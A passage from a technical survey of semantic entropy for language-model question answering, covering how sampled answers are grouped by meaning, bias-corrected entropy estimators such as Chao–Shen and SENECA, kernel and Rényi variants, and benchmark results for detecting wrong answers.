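*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for an NLI model on short answers. Claude 4.5 checked how the model had grouped the answers, and people reviewed Claude's verdicts, so the human check was not independent. Language models that judge whole lists seem to do less well. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a model scored lists of five answers on how well the answers agreed in meaning. For 66 of 100 lists, its score matched the one two human annotators settled on, and for 91 it was within one point.

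Most of the errors in the 94% study involved refusals. The NLI model put differently worded versions of "I don't know" into different groups. Suppose eight of ten answers decline to name a capital and two say Canberra. If all the refusals form one group, the leading answer is a refusal, with 80%. If each refusal gets its own group, the model seems to be answering almost at random. Matta, Naphade and Zou (*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, 2026) leave refusals out before calculating shares, which would give Canberra 100%. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues set uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". A report of an answer distribution should therefore give the number of refusals separately.

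Knowing a test's error rates is not always enough to correct for them. An equivalence test probably confuses close meanings more often than distant ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study the effect of such differences in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, for three meanings and a test whose error rates are known. They prove that the entropy is easier to estimate when every meaning has the same rate of missed matches and every pair has the same rate of false matches than in the cases they study where these rates vary. The proof covers tests so weak that nobody could reliably recover the groups from their results, so we can conclude little from it about a test that is right 94% of the time.

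### Does the choice of test matter?

Researchers used to treat the choice of test as minor. Farquhar and colleagues saw limited gains from switching between ready-made tests, and McCabe and colleagues used an NLI model because it did about as well as a language model and needed less compute. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the tests performed alike because none of them suited the task.

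Every method can be divided into a comparison step, which scores how similar two answers are, and an aggregation step, which combines the scores into one measure of uncertainty. Semantic entropy and the fractional count above differ in how they aggregate. Most research has gone into aggregation, while the comparison usually relies on a model trained for another purpose.

To find out how such models fail, Hoche and colleagues built sets of answer pairs from NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Each set has 1,000 pairs, except the one for internal states, which has 491. The table gives average similarity scores. The last column is for an encoder they trained.

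| Pairs | Same answer? | Ready-made test | Score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Embeddings | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | No | Internal states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| A full sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
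| A full sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | Embeddings | 0.36 | 0.57 |

In a typical pair from the first row, the two answers are identical except that one says Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and the other says Alfred Wallace did. The embeddings mostly reflect the shared topic and wording. "Internal states" are a language model's activations at the last token of an answer. They depend heavily on how a sentence ends, so they are much the same for "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film".

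The encoder gives contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91, but gives only 0.36 to a sentence and a bare name that give the same answer. No single threshold can accept most of these sentence-and-name pairs and reject most contradictory pairs.

The NLI score of 0.29 is an average over both directions of entailment. Hoche and colleagues attribute it to the extra detail in the longer answer, which the shorter one doesn't entail. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average would be at least 0.5 if the model had reliably recognized that the longer answer entails the shorter one. It must often have missed that entailment too. The pairs are also extreme by design, since each combines the shortest and the longest of up to twenty answers.

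This kind of weakness would badly distort the Australia example. Suppose the test works correctly except that it never matches a short reply with a full sentence. "Canberra." and "It's Canberra." would form one group, and the four full sentences naming Canberra would form another. The two Sydney answers would also end up in separate groups. The test would produce six groups instead of four, and the largest would have a share of 40%.

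### Training a test for the purpose

Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They drew ten answers to each of 3,160 questions, and another model labelled each answer right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example consists of a right answer $a$, a second right answer $p$ and a wrong answer $n$ to the same question. The encoder reads each answer together with the question, and training reduces the loss

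$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. The loss is zero once the two right answers are more similar to each other than the first is to the wrong one, by a margin of at least 0.2. Since all three answers share a topic and often a sentence structure, the encoder has to learn to focus on the fact that answers the question. Using wrong answers to the same question proved important. Wrong answers taken from other questions gave much smaller gains.

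The encoder never trains on pairs of wrong answers that agree, so it might have learned to recognize correctness instead of equivalence. Hoche and colleagues give one example that suggests otherwise, in which two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France score 0.98, about the same as two naming Paris. A bigger concern is the assumption that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. This fails for "Name one Spanish-speaking country", where the encoder would learn to treat "Spain" and "Mexico" as equivalent.

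They then used the encoder in seven existing methods for estimating uncertainty and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset, including questions about images. The encoder improved AUROC in 120 of 126 cases. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method with the new encoder averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best method without it. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The encoder was also about thirty times faster than the NLI model.

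These results show that the comparison step can matter a great deal, but some of the gain may come from the setup. The models were free to answer at any length, which makes their answers harder for an NLI model to compare. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.58 with the NLI model and 0.84 with the new encoder. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for a single brief sentence, which makes answers easier to compare. Asking for short answers might achieve part of the improvement without the new encoder, although a format instruction also changes the answer distribution, as the experiment with music albums showed. All the entailment methods in the comparison used an NLI model, so the study does not show whether the encoder would beat a strong language model as judge.

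Even with the trained encoder, the results depend on the threshold. For the version of semantic entropy that counts answers, AUROC rose from 0.66 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.75 at 0.7. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5, which gave 0.72, because picking the best value after seeing the test results would have been unfair to the other methods.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about ready-made embeddings in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*. They drop entailment and embed each answer together with its question, using an encoder they did not train. K-medoids, a clustering algorithm, then sorts the answers into groups, each built around one actual answer. They try different numbers of groups, reject any grouping that contains a loose group, and favor groups that are tight and far apart. This method had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 pairings of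 four models with five datasets.

The margins were small. For Falcon-7B on TriviaQA, the new method scored 0.796 and ordinary semantic entropy 0.791, each with an uncertainty of about 0.02. Raveendran and colleagues also used answers already marked right or wrong to tune two settings for each combination of model and dataset. Entailment grouping needs no such labels. As they describe it, the algorithm forms a single group only when all the embeddings are practically identical, so ten answers that all name Canberra, but in two different wordings, would end up in at least two groups.

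The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Even in Hoche and colleagues' tests, generic embeddings did better on average than semantic entropy with an NLI model, at 0.68 against 0.61. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so there was little variation in wording that could cause an encoder to make errors. The choice of test probably matters little when all the answers are a few words long, but much more when they range from fragments to paragraphs.

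### The same for what purpose?

The right grouping sometimes depends on how the answer will be used. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer was 1998 and two were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the test put them in different groups and the method flagged a likely confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues count this as a failure, since the exact day was probably irrelevant to the question. But the distinction would be useful to someone compiling a chronology, because an answer of "1998" is no evidence that the model can give the correct day.

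A looser test would join these answers. For short answers about biographical facts, Farquhar and colleagues accept a match if at least one answer entails the other and neither contradicts the other. But this relation isn't transitive. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, the standard procedure puts all three in one group. If it comes last, the two dates form separate groups, and "1998" joins whichever date came first. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) records which answers imply each other and which are incompatible, instead of forcing such cases into groups.

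Medical answers can be harder to group. *Calibrated?* (2026) prompts a language model to group answers by clinical meaning, putting them together if they recommend the same drug or drug class and separating them if they recommend different drugs. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs of the same class, so the prompt supports either decision. The paper calls the grouping of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined" and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. A reasonable grouping is enough for a rough warning signal. The argument is weaker for comparing two models, because a difference in how precisely they phrase their answers can look like a difference in certainty.

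The safest approach is to decide which answers count as the same before looking at the results, write that decision into the prompt or rule, and check some of the groups by hand. If grouping "1998" with "1 October 1998" changes a conclusion, that conclusion depends on the grouping as much as on the model.

### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person rarely entail each other, even if they agree on every fact they share, because each contains details the other leaves out. A test that requires mutual entailment would therefore put nearly every long answer in its own group. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that a single score for the whole text is also little help to a reader who wants to know which sentence to doubt.

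Matching the texts claim by claim is difficult too. According to *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, one answer may split a claim that another states in one piece, or merge it with something else. Repeatedly generating the next sentence doesn't help either. Farquhar and colleagues found that a new sentence might be about the person's family one time and their profession the next, which shows uncertainty about what to mention rather than about the facts.

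Their solution is to turn each claim back into short questions. They tested it on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. A language model breaks each biography into separate claims. It then writes six questions that each claim could answer, without giving away the claim's facts. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The equivalence test groups these answers and the original claim by meaning, and the average semantic entropy over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

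Suppose a biography says that a woman studied chemistry in Leeds. One question might be "What subject did she study?". If all three new answers are "chemistry", they support that part of the claim. If they are "physics", "law" and "chemistry", the model probably made the subject up. The looser test is useful here because the claim entails the answer "chemistry", but "chemistry" doesn't entail anything about Leeds. A strict test would therefore reject the answer even though it matches the claim.

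Farquhar and colleagues found that the questions were the main source of errors, because some missed the point of the claim. The breakdown into claims can also go wrong, although they agreed with it in every case in their own data. *IUQ* (2026), a later method with the same basic steps, gives the example of an extracted claim that could be split further because it contains both a birth year and a birthplace. It allows up to three questions per claim so that they can cover different parts.

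The procedure requires many model calls. Six questions with three answers each make 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography with seven claims, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers. *SeSE* (2025) notes that the procedure also adds assumptions. One concerns the new answers, which come from new prompts, each with its own answer distribution. Farquhar and colleagues include the biography up to that point in each prompt, so the score measures how consistently the model answers questions about a claim after writing the preceding text, not how often the claim would appear if the model wrote the biography again.

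## From groups of answers to semantic entropy

After grouping, the ten answers about Australia's capital come down to four counts: six for Canberra, two for Sydney, and one each for Melbourne and Perth. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, condenses these counts into a single number:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every meaning the model could express, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample.

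### Two ways to estimate it

The simpler method uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. Farquhar and colleagues call the result *discrete semantic entropy*. For the Australia example it is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

or 1.57 bits. Since $e^{1.09}$ is about 3, the model is as uncertain as one that chooses evenly among three cities. Without grouping, the ten different strings have an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, which corresponds to ten equally likely answers.

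The discrete method needs only the text of the answers, so anyone who can send prompts to a model can use it. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time.

Their main method does need those probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group and divides by the total for all groups:

$$\hat p(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}$$

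A string that turns up several times should enter these sums only once, because its probability already reflects how common it is.

Weighting answers by their probability penalises long ones. Suppose a sample contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra", written in eight tokens with probability 0.8 each, and "Sydney.", written in two tokens with probability 0.5 each. The first string has a probability of $0.8^8$, or 0.17, and the second 0.25. Sydney gets 60% of the weight, even though the model was more confident in every token of the Canberra answer. The usual remedy is *length normalisation*, which replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. That gives 0.8 for Canberra and 0.5 for Sydney, so Canberra gets 62% of the weight.

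The normalised values are no longer probabilities of strings, and several can add up to more than one, so dividing by the total is essential. Kuhn and colleagues point out that length normalisation amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests it made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it has little theoretical justification, but use it because it works.

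Token probabilities are also harder to use with reasoning models, because the probabilities of a final answer are conditional on the one chain of reasoning before it. Counting samples avoids this problem, since each sample includes a new chain.

The two methods usually agree for models that answer directly. McCabe and colleagues compared the group probabilities from each method for five open models and found them nearly identical on average. Token probabilities help most when the samples happen to include a very rare answer. If the model answers "Perth" once in a thousand tries and Perth happens to be one of the ten samples, counting gives it a share of 0.1, but the string's low probability would show that the answer is rare.

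The 2023 paper used a third formula, which averages $-\log p(C_i)$ over the groups and counts each group once. For the Australia example, it gives 1.68 nats. Kuhn and colleagues describe this estimator as unbiased, but it gives Perth as much weight as Canberra, and it would return 1.68 instead of 1.09 even if the four probabilities were known exactly. Its values can't be compared with later ones. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticises the 2023 paper for lacking proper theoretical grounding, and rederives semantic entropy from the standard treatment of uncertainty in classification.

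### Why small samples understate entropy

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Someone who tosses it twice and calculates the entropy from the observed shares of heads and tails gets 0.69 if the tosses differ and zero if they match. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

The same thing happens with any distribution that has more than one outcome. Random variation makes the observed shares more uneven in some samples and less uneven in others, but entropy is a concave function, so the losses outweigh the gains. For a distribution with $r$ possible outcomes and a large number of samples $n$, *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the average shortfall as roughly

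$$\frac{r-1}{2n} \text{ nats}$$

If the shares in the Australia example were the true probabilities, the formula would give a shortfall of 0.15 nats with ten samples. The exact shortfall is 0.17, so the average estimate would be 0.91 instead of 1.09. In 59% of such sets of ten, at least one of Melbourne and Perth would not appear.

The number of samples also limits the discrete estimate. Ten samples can form at most ten groups, so the estimate cannot exceed $\ln 10$. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) draws five answers per question, which limits its estimate to 2.32 bits. A model with twenty equally likely answers and one with two thousand would both score close to that limit.

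The shortfall is worse for long outputs because they can differ in more ways. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimated the entropy of whole responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without grouping them by meaning, and the estimate kept rising as the number of samples increased from 4 to 64.

The simplest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds back the expected shortfall, estimated as $(K-1)/(2n)$, where $K$ is the number of groups that appeared. This brings the Australia estimate to 1.24 nats. The formula uses $K$ in place of the true number of meanings, so the correction is too small when the sample misses many of them.

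Some conclusions hold even without correcting for the bias. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) drew five completions after each step of a chain of reasoning and tested whether entropy fell at every step. If two entropy estimates have the same number of groups, the correction raises both equally and the difference between them stays the same. If the numbers of groups differ by one, the correction changes the difference by only 0.1 nats. The smallest rise in entropy the paper counted was 0.12 nats, so a correction of that size would not have reversed it.

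### Estimating what the sample missed

Ecologists have worked on the problem of estimating what a sample has missed since the early 1940s. The naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. Sampled answers correspond to trapped butterflies and their meanings to species, so any method for estimating unseen species can also be applied to unseen meanings.

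One such method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. It estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared, from the number of things that appeared exactly once. Imagine that any one of the ten answers had come last. It would have been a new meaning only if none of the other nine expressed it, which is true of the Melbourne answer and the Perth answer. Two times in ten, then, the last answer would have been new, so the chance that the next one will be new is about 0.2. If $f_1$ is the number of groups with a single member, the estimated *coverage*, meaning the total probability of the meanings already seen, is

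$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} = 1 - \frac{2}{10} = 0.8$$

McCabe and colleagues estimate the total number of meanings by dividing the observed number by the coverage. Here that gives 4 / 0.8 = 5, so the model could probably give about one more city. The calculation assumes that unseen meanings are, on average, about as probable as the observed ones. They are usually rarer, so the true number may well be higher.

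In 2003, Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen used the coverage to correct entropy. Their estimator has two steps. It first multiplies every observed share by the coverage, which makes room for the unseen meanings. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning of that probability would appear in the sample at all:

$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

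The second step accounts for rare meanings that the sample missed by giving more weight to the rare meanings that did appear. A meaning with a probability of 0.08 appears in only 57% of samples of ten answers, so each one that does appear counts as about 1.8 meanings.

| City | Share | Contribution to plain entropy | Adjusted share | Chance of appearing in ten samples | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
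| Canberra | 0.6 | 0.306 | 0.48 | 99.9% | 0.353 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.322 | 0.16 | 83% | 0.355 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.08 | 57% | 0.357 |
| Perth | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.08 | 57% | 0.357 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.09 | 0.80 | | 1.42 |

The corrected entropy is 1.42 nats, or about 4.1 equally likely answers instead of 3.

This correction depends heavily on the groups with one member, and those often result from grouping errors. If the equivalence test wrongly puts "The capital of Australia is Canberra" in a group of its own, the plain estimate rises from 1.09 to 1.36. The corrected estimate rises more, from 1.42 to 1.81, because the formula counts the stray sentence as further evidence of unseen meanings.

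The corrected estimate can also be far too high when a small sample happens to include a rare answer. If a model says Canberra 99% of the time and Sydney 1% of the time, its true entropy is 0.06 nats. When one answer in a sample of ten is Sydney, the plain estimate is 0.33 nats and the corrected one is 0.53. McCabe and colleagues found three such cases, all from one model, in which a corrected estimate was about ten times too high.

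### Testing the corrections

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five open models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: HotpotQA, which requires combining facts; SQuAD 2.0, a reading test; BioASQ, a biomedical set; and their own set of 131 questions, each with several right answers. They sampled answers at temperature 1 without truncating the distribution. For each question, they compared estimates from ten answers with a reference value calculated from 100.

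They also proposed a hybrid estimator, which uses the Chao–Shen formula but calculates the coverage from a different estimate of the number of meanings. That estimate is the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and the fractional count that Lin and colleagues calculate from pairwise similarities. The hybrid helps when all ten answers differ, because the Good–Turing coverage is then zero and the Chao–Shen formula breaks down. In the Australia example, with clean groups, the fractional count is 4 and the Good–Turing estimate is 5, so the hybrid uses the larger, 5, and also gives 1.42.

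The table shows the mean squared difference from the reference, averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Plain | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Several right answers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| All four | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The hybrid had the smallest error for every model on every set of questions. Still, even the best estimate was typically off by about 0.7 (the square root of 0.51), a sizeable fraction of the true entropy.

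The reference value is itself an estimate. McCabe and colleagues calculated it with the probability-weighted method, which has the same downward bias as counting. They show that each further batch of ten answers added little information well before the hundredth answer. But the estimate can keep rising slowly for a long time when many rare meanings remain unseen. For 20 possible meanings, the rough formula above gives a shortfall of only 0.1 nats at 100 samples, which hardly matters here, but for several hundred meanings the shortfall would be considerable. The reference is therefore probably least reliable where the ten-sample estimates did worst, as on BioASQ.

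Grouping errors could push the reference the other way. A set of 100 answers will contain more unusual wordings than a set of ten, and each one that the equivalence test fails to recognise may form a false group. The experiment shows that a corrected estimate from ten answers comes closer to the result that 100 answers would give with the same equivalence test.

Simulations avoid the problem because the true entropy is known. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) ran them on 72 distributions with between 2 and 50 possible outcomes, drawing ten samples at a time and repeating each test 1,000 times. They also introduced a new method for estimating the missing mass. It starts with a guess $m$, shrinks the observed shares to make room for it, and divides $m$ evenly among an estimated number of unseen outcomes. The method then uses this complete distribution to calculate how much probability a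 sample of $n$ should miss on average, and looks for the value of $m$ that equals the result.

If the Australia example has one unseen city, the two agree at about 0.13, compared with the Good–Turing estimate of 0.2. Putting 0.13 into the Chao–Shen formula gives an entropy of 1.41 nats, almost the same as before.

The methods differed more in the simulations. When there were more possible outcomes than samples, the root-mean-square error, averaged over the eight families of distributions, was 1.18 for the plain estimate, 0.69 for Chao–Shen and 0.52 for SENECA. With ten outcomes or fewer, the errors were 0.35, 0.29 and 0.28. McCabe and Huang also sampled from 58 collections of tropical insects, treating each as a complete population, and SENECA again ranked first overall.

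The benefit on language models was small. McCabe and Huang used the estimators to rank answers by how likely they were to be wrong, and SENECA and four other alternatives to the plain estimate scored within 0.001 of one another in AUROC. They point out that ranking doesn't require an accurate entropy. An estimate that is always 20% too low puts questions in the same order as a perfect one. The corrections are more useful when the value itself matters, for example when someone compares a ten-sample estimate with one based on 100 samples.

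No estimator can remove the bias for every distribution, and the ones that reduce it most tend to vary more from sample to sample. If the budget allows, drawing more answers is safer than relying on a correction.

### What entropy leaves out

Suppose a second model answers the Australia question with Canberra four times, Sydney three times and Melbourne three times. Its semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, exactly the same as the first model's, even though the first model gives one answer far more often than its few stray alternatives and the second splits its answers almost evenly among three cities.

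The second model gave each of its cities at least twice, so its estimated coverage is 1 and its corrected (Chao–Shen) entropy estimate is 1.11, compared with 1.42 for the first model.

Other summaries also tell them apart. Many belong to one family, the Rényi entropies:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

The *order* $\alpha$ controls how much weight common meanings get relative to rare ones, and $e^{H_\alpha}$ is again an effective number of answers. At order 0, every meaning counts equally. As the order approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary entropy. At order 2, the entropy depends on the chance that two answers have the same meaning, and as the order goes to infinity, it depends only on the share of the most common meaning.

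| Effective number of answers | Counts 6, 2, 1, 1 | Counts 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (number of meanings) | 4 | 3 |
| Order 1 (ordinary entropy) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Order 2 (chance that two answers agree) | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Infinite order (share of the leading answer) | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The first model is more uncertain than the second when measured by the number of meanings, but less uncertain when measured by the share of its most common answer. The share is more useful to someone who plans to use the most common answer, while the number of meanings is more useful to someone worried about unusual answers, though it depends heavily on how many samples they drew.

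The number of distinct meanings is a crude but informative measure. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per trivia question from a model with 30 billion parameters. The ten answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings on questions the model answered correctly and 3.9 on those it got wrong.

None of these summaries show which answer is most common. A model that names Sydney six times and Canberra twice has the same entropy, the same number of meanings and the same share for its most common answer as a model that names Canberra six times and Sydney twice.

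They also ignore how close the meanings are to each other. In the BSkyB example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" count as two separate answers, just like "1998" and "2005". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with a matrix of similarities between answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then also add up to one and can take the place of the probabilities:

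$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states. For two equally common answers with similarity $a$, the eigenvalues are $(1+a)/2$ and $(1-a)/2$. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as for a fair coin, if the answers have nothing in common ($a = 0$), and zero if they are identical ($a = 1$). With a similarity of 0.9, which might be reasonable for the two BSkyB dates, it is 0.20 nats.

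Nikitin and colleagues prove that this measure includes semantic entropy as a special case, in which answers are similar only to others in their own group. It can also distinguish between cases that semantic entropy cannot, such as three unrelated answers and three closely related ones with the same shares. Across 60 pairings of models and datasets, it usually identified wrong answers better than semantic entropy did.

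The result depends on how the similarities are measured. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, ready-made embeddings gave contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91. At that similarity, a model that credits *The Origin of Species* to Darwin half the time and to Wallace the other half would have an entropy of only 0.18 nats, and would look almost certain. Nikitin and colleagues avoid this mistake by using an entailment model. They compare each pair of answers in both directions, and for each direction they add 1 to the weight of the link between the answers for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and nothing for a contradiction.

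A *heat kernel*, which works like heat spreading through a network, then turns the links into similarities. The setting $t$ controls how long the heat spreads, and changing it can change the entropy a lot. For ten answers that are all neutral towards one another, the entropy is 2.23 nats when $t$ is 0.1 and 1.30 nats when $t$ is 0.3. Kernel entropies are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings, and a value of 1.30 does not mean that the model chooses among $e^{1.30}$ distinct answers.

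Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, combine both ideas. They let an answer belong partly to several groups, so the grouping doesn't depend on the order of the answers, and apply a Rényi entropy to the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. The user can choose how much rare meanings count, but must also choose the number of groups, how sharply to divide answers among them, and how to combine embeddings with entailment scores. Discrete semantic entropy has none of these settings once the groups are fixed, and anyone can recalculate it from the counts.

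## Using disagreement to find wrong answers

If a question has only one right answer, at most one meaning group can be right. The largest group in the Australia example has a share of 60%, so an answer drawn from that distribution is right at most 60% of the time, whatever the capital is. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the answers can be, but answers can also all agree and be wrong. Ten answers of "Sydney" have an entropy of zero, just as ten answers of "Canberra" do.

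Nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate semantic entropy, so it could serve as a warning. When the entropy is high, a system could refuse to answer, look the answer up, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Researchers test this warning on questions whose answers they already know.

### Scoring a warning

Suppose a model answers questions about five capitals ten times each and reports its most common answer. All the counts are fictional.

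| Country | Ten answers | Entropy (nats) | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 Paris | 0 | Right |
| Japan | 9 Tokyo, 1 Kyoto | 0.33 | Right |
| Turkey | 6 Istanbul, 3 Ankara, 1 Izmir | 0.90 | Wrong |
| Australia | 6 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 Melbourne, 1 Perth | 1.09 | Right |
| Kazakhstan | 4 Almaty, 2 Astana, 2 Tashkent, 1 Bishkek, 1 Shymkent | 1.47 | Wrong |

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of them. The exception is the pair of Turkey and Australia, where the right answer has the higher entropy. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

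Someone who plans to have the model refuse uncertain questions will care more about its accuracy on the rest. This model gets 60% right if it answers everything and 75% if it refuses the question about Kazakhstan. Refusing Australia as well lowers accuracy to 67%, and refusing Turkey too raises it to 100%. Farquhar and colleagues call this *rejection accuracy* and summarise it over all cut-offs by the area under its curve, or AURAC. An accurate model gets a high AURAC even if its warning signal is poor, so AURAC is useful for comparing signals on one model but not across models.

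### The 2024 test

A 2024 *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy widely known. The researchers tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of 400 questions, which covered trivia, Google searches, biomedicine, Wikipedia passages and elementary maths. They withheld the passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study with the passages included. For each question, they drew ten answers at temperature 1 to calculate the entropy and one more at temperature 0.1, which they marked right or wrong.

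| Warning signal | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

The researchers asked the model about its own answer by showing it the sampled answers, then its main answer, and recording the probability it gave to "True", a method known as *P(True)*. The prompt included up to twenty solved examples. The classifier used the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers the network computes while predicting a token, and was trained on questions with known answers. It did even worse when the training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

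The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors, so 0.790 probably understates how well entropy detects confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that confabulations must be a main type of error, because a classifier that could learn to spot any type of error still did worse than entropy. This argument is weaker, because the classifier was simple and had 400 training examples, so it may just have learned poorly.

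They then scored the 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to long text. It gave the best accuracy on the remaining claims when up to a fifth were discarded, and beyond that P(True) was slightly better. But the test was small, with only 45 false claims and 105 true ones. At that size, an AUROC near 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09, and claims about the same person are not independent.

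*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores a claim with less computation. It draws 25 new answers to the original prompt, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open, and calculates the entropy over those three labels. But a claim that all 25 answers contradict has an entropy of zero, the same as a claim that all 25 support.

### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy has not consistently outperformed other warning signals in later tests. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared seven warning signals on four open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of 100 questions (trivia, clear factual questions and ambiguous ones), and a person marked the answers.

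Semantic entropy did not come first in any of the twelve combinations. Asking the model about its answer worked best in six, three with P(True) and three with a confidence level stated in words or numbers. The probability of the answer's tokens worked best in three. In the other three, the best signal was the share of sampled answers that did not contradict the reported one. This share also measures agreement, but it came last for both Llama models on trivia. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for semantic entropy.

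Plain entropy came last in nine of the twelve. Grouping answers by meaning therefore still helped, but it no longer had a large lead over asking the model whether its answer was true, the method called P(True). Farquhar and colleagues had seen P(True) improve with model size and suggested that it might catch up.

Other results vary widely. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy for Llama 3.2 1B had an AUROC of 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.54 on another. The model got almost every question in the second set wrong, which left few right answers to compare with the wrong ones. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for the best run of its own detector, which combines 31 features, including semantic entropy. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) tested models that answer questions about sound recordings. Semantic entropy was among the most reliable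 signals on general audio questions, but the signals' rankings were less stable elsewhere.

Errors in grouping could explain some of the low scores, since semantic entropy did much better when Hoche and colleagues used an improved equivalence test. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports such an error on the question "What is the capital of Australia?". Several samples named Canberra but added invented history and statistics, so the entailment test put them in different groups and the entropy came out near its maximum. When the researchers grouped only the short final answers, semantic entropy predicted the errors of Gemma 3 1B on grade-school maths with an AUROC of 0.87.

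Most of these models are small. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such questions, and their remaining mistakes may be of a different kind.

### The same wrong answer every time

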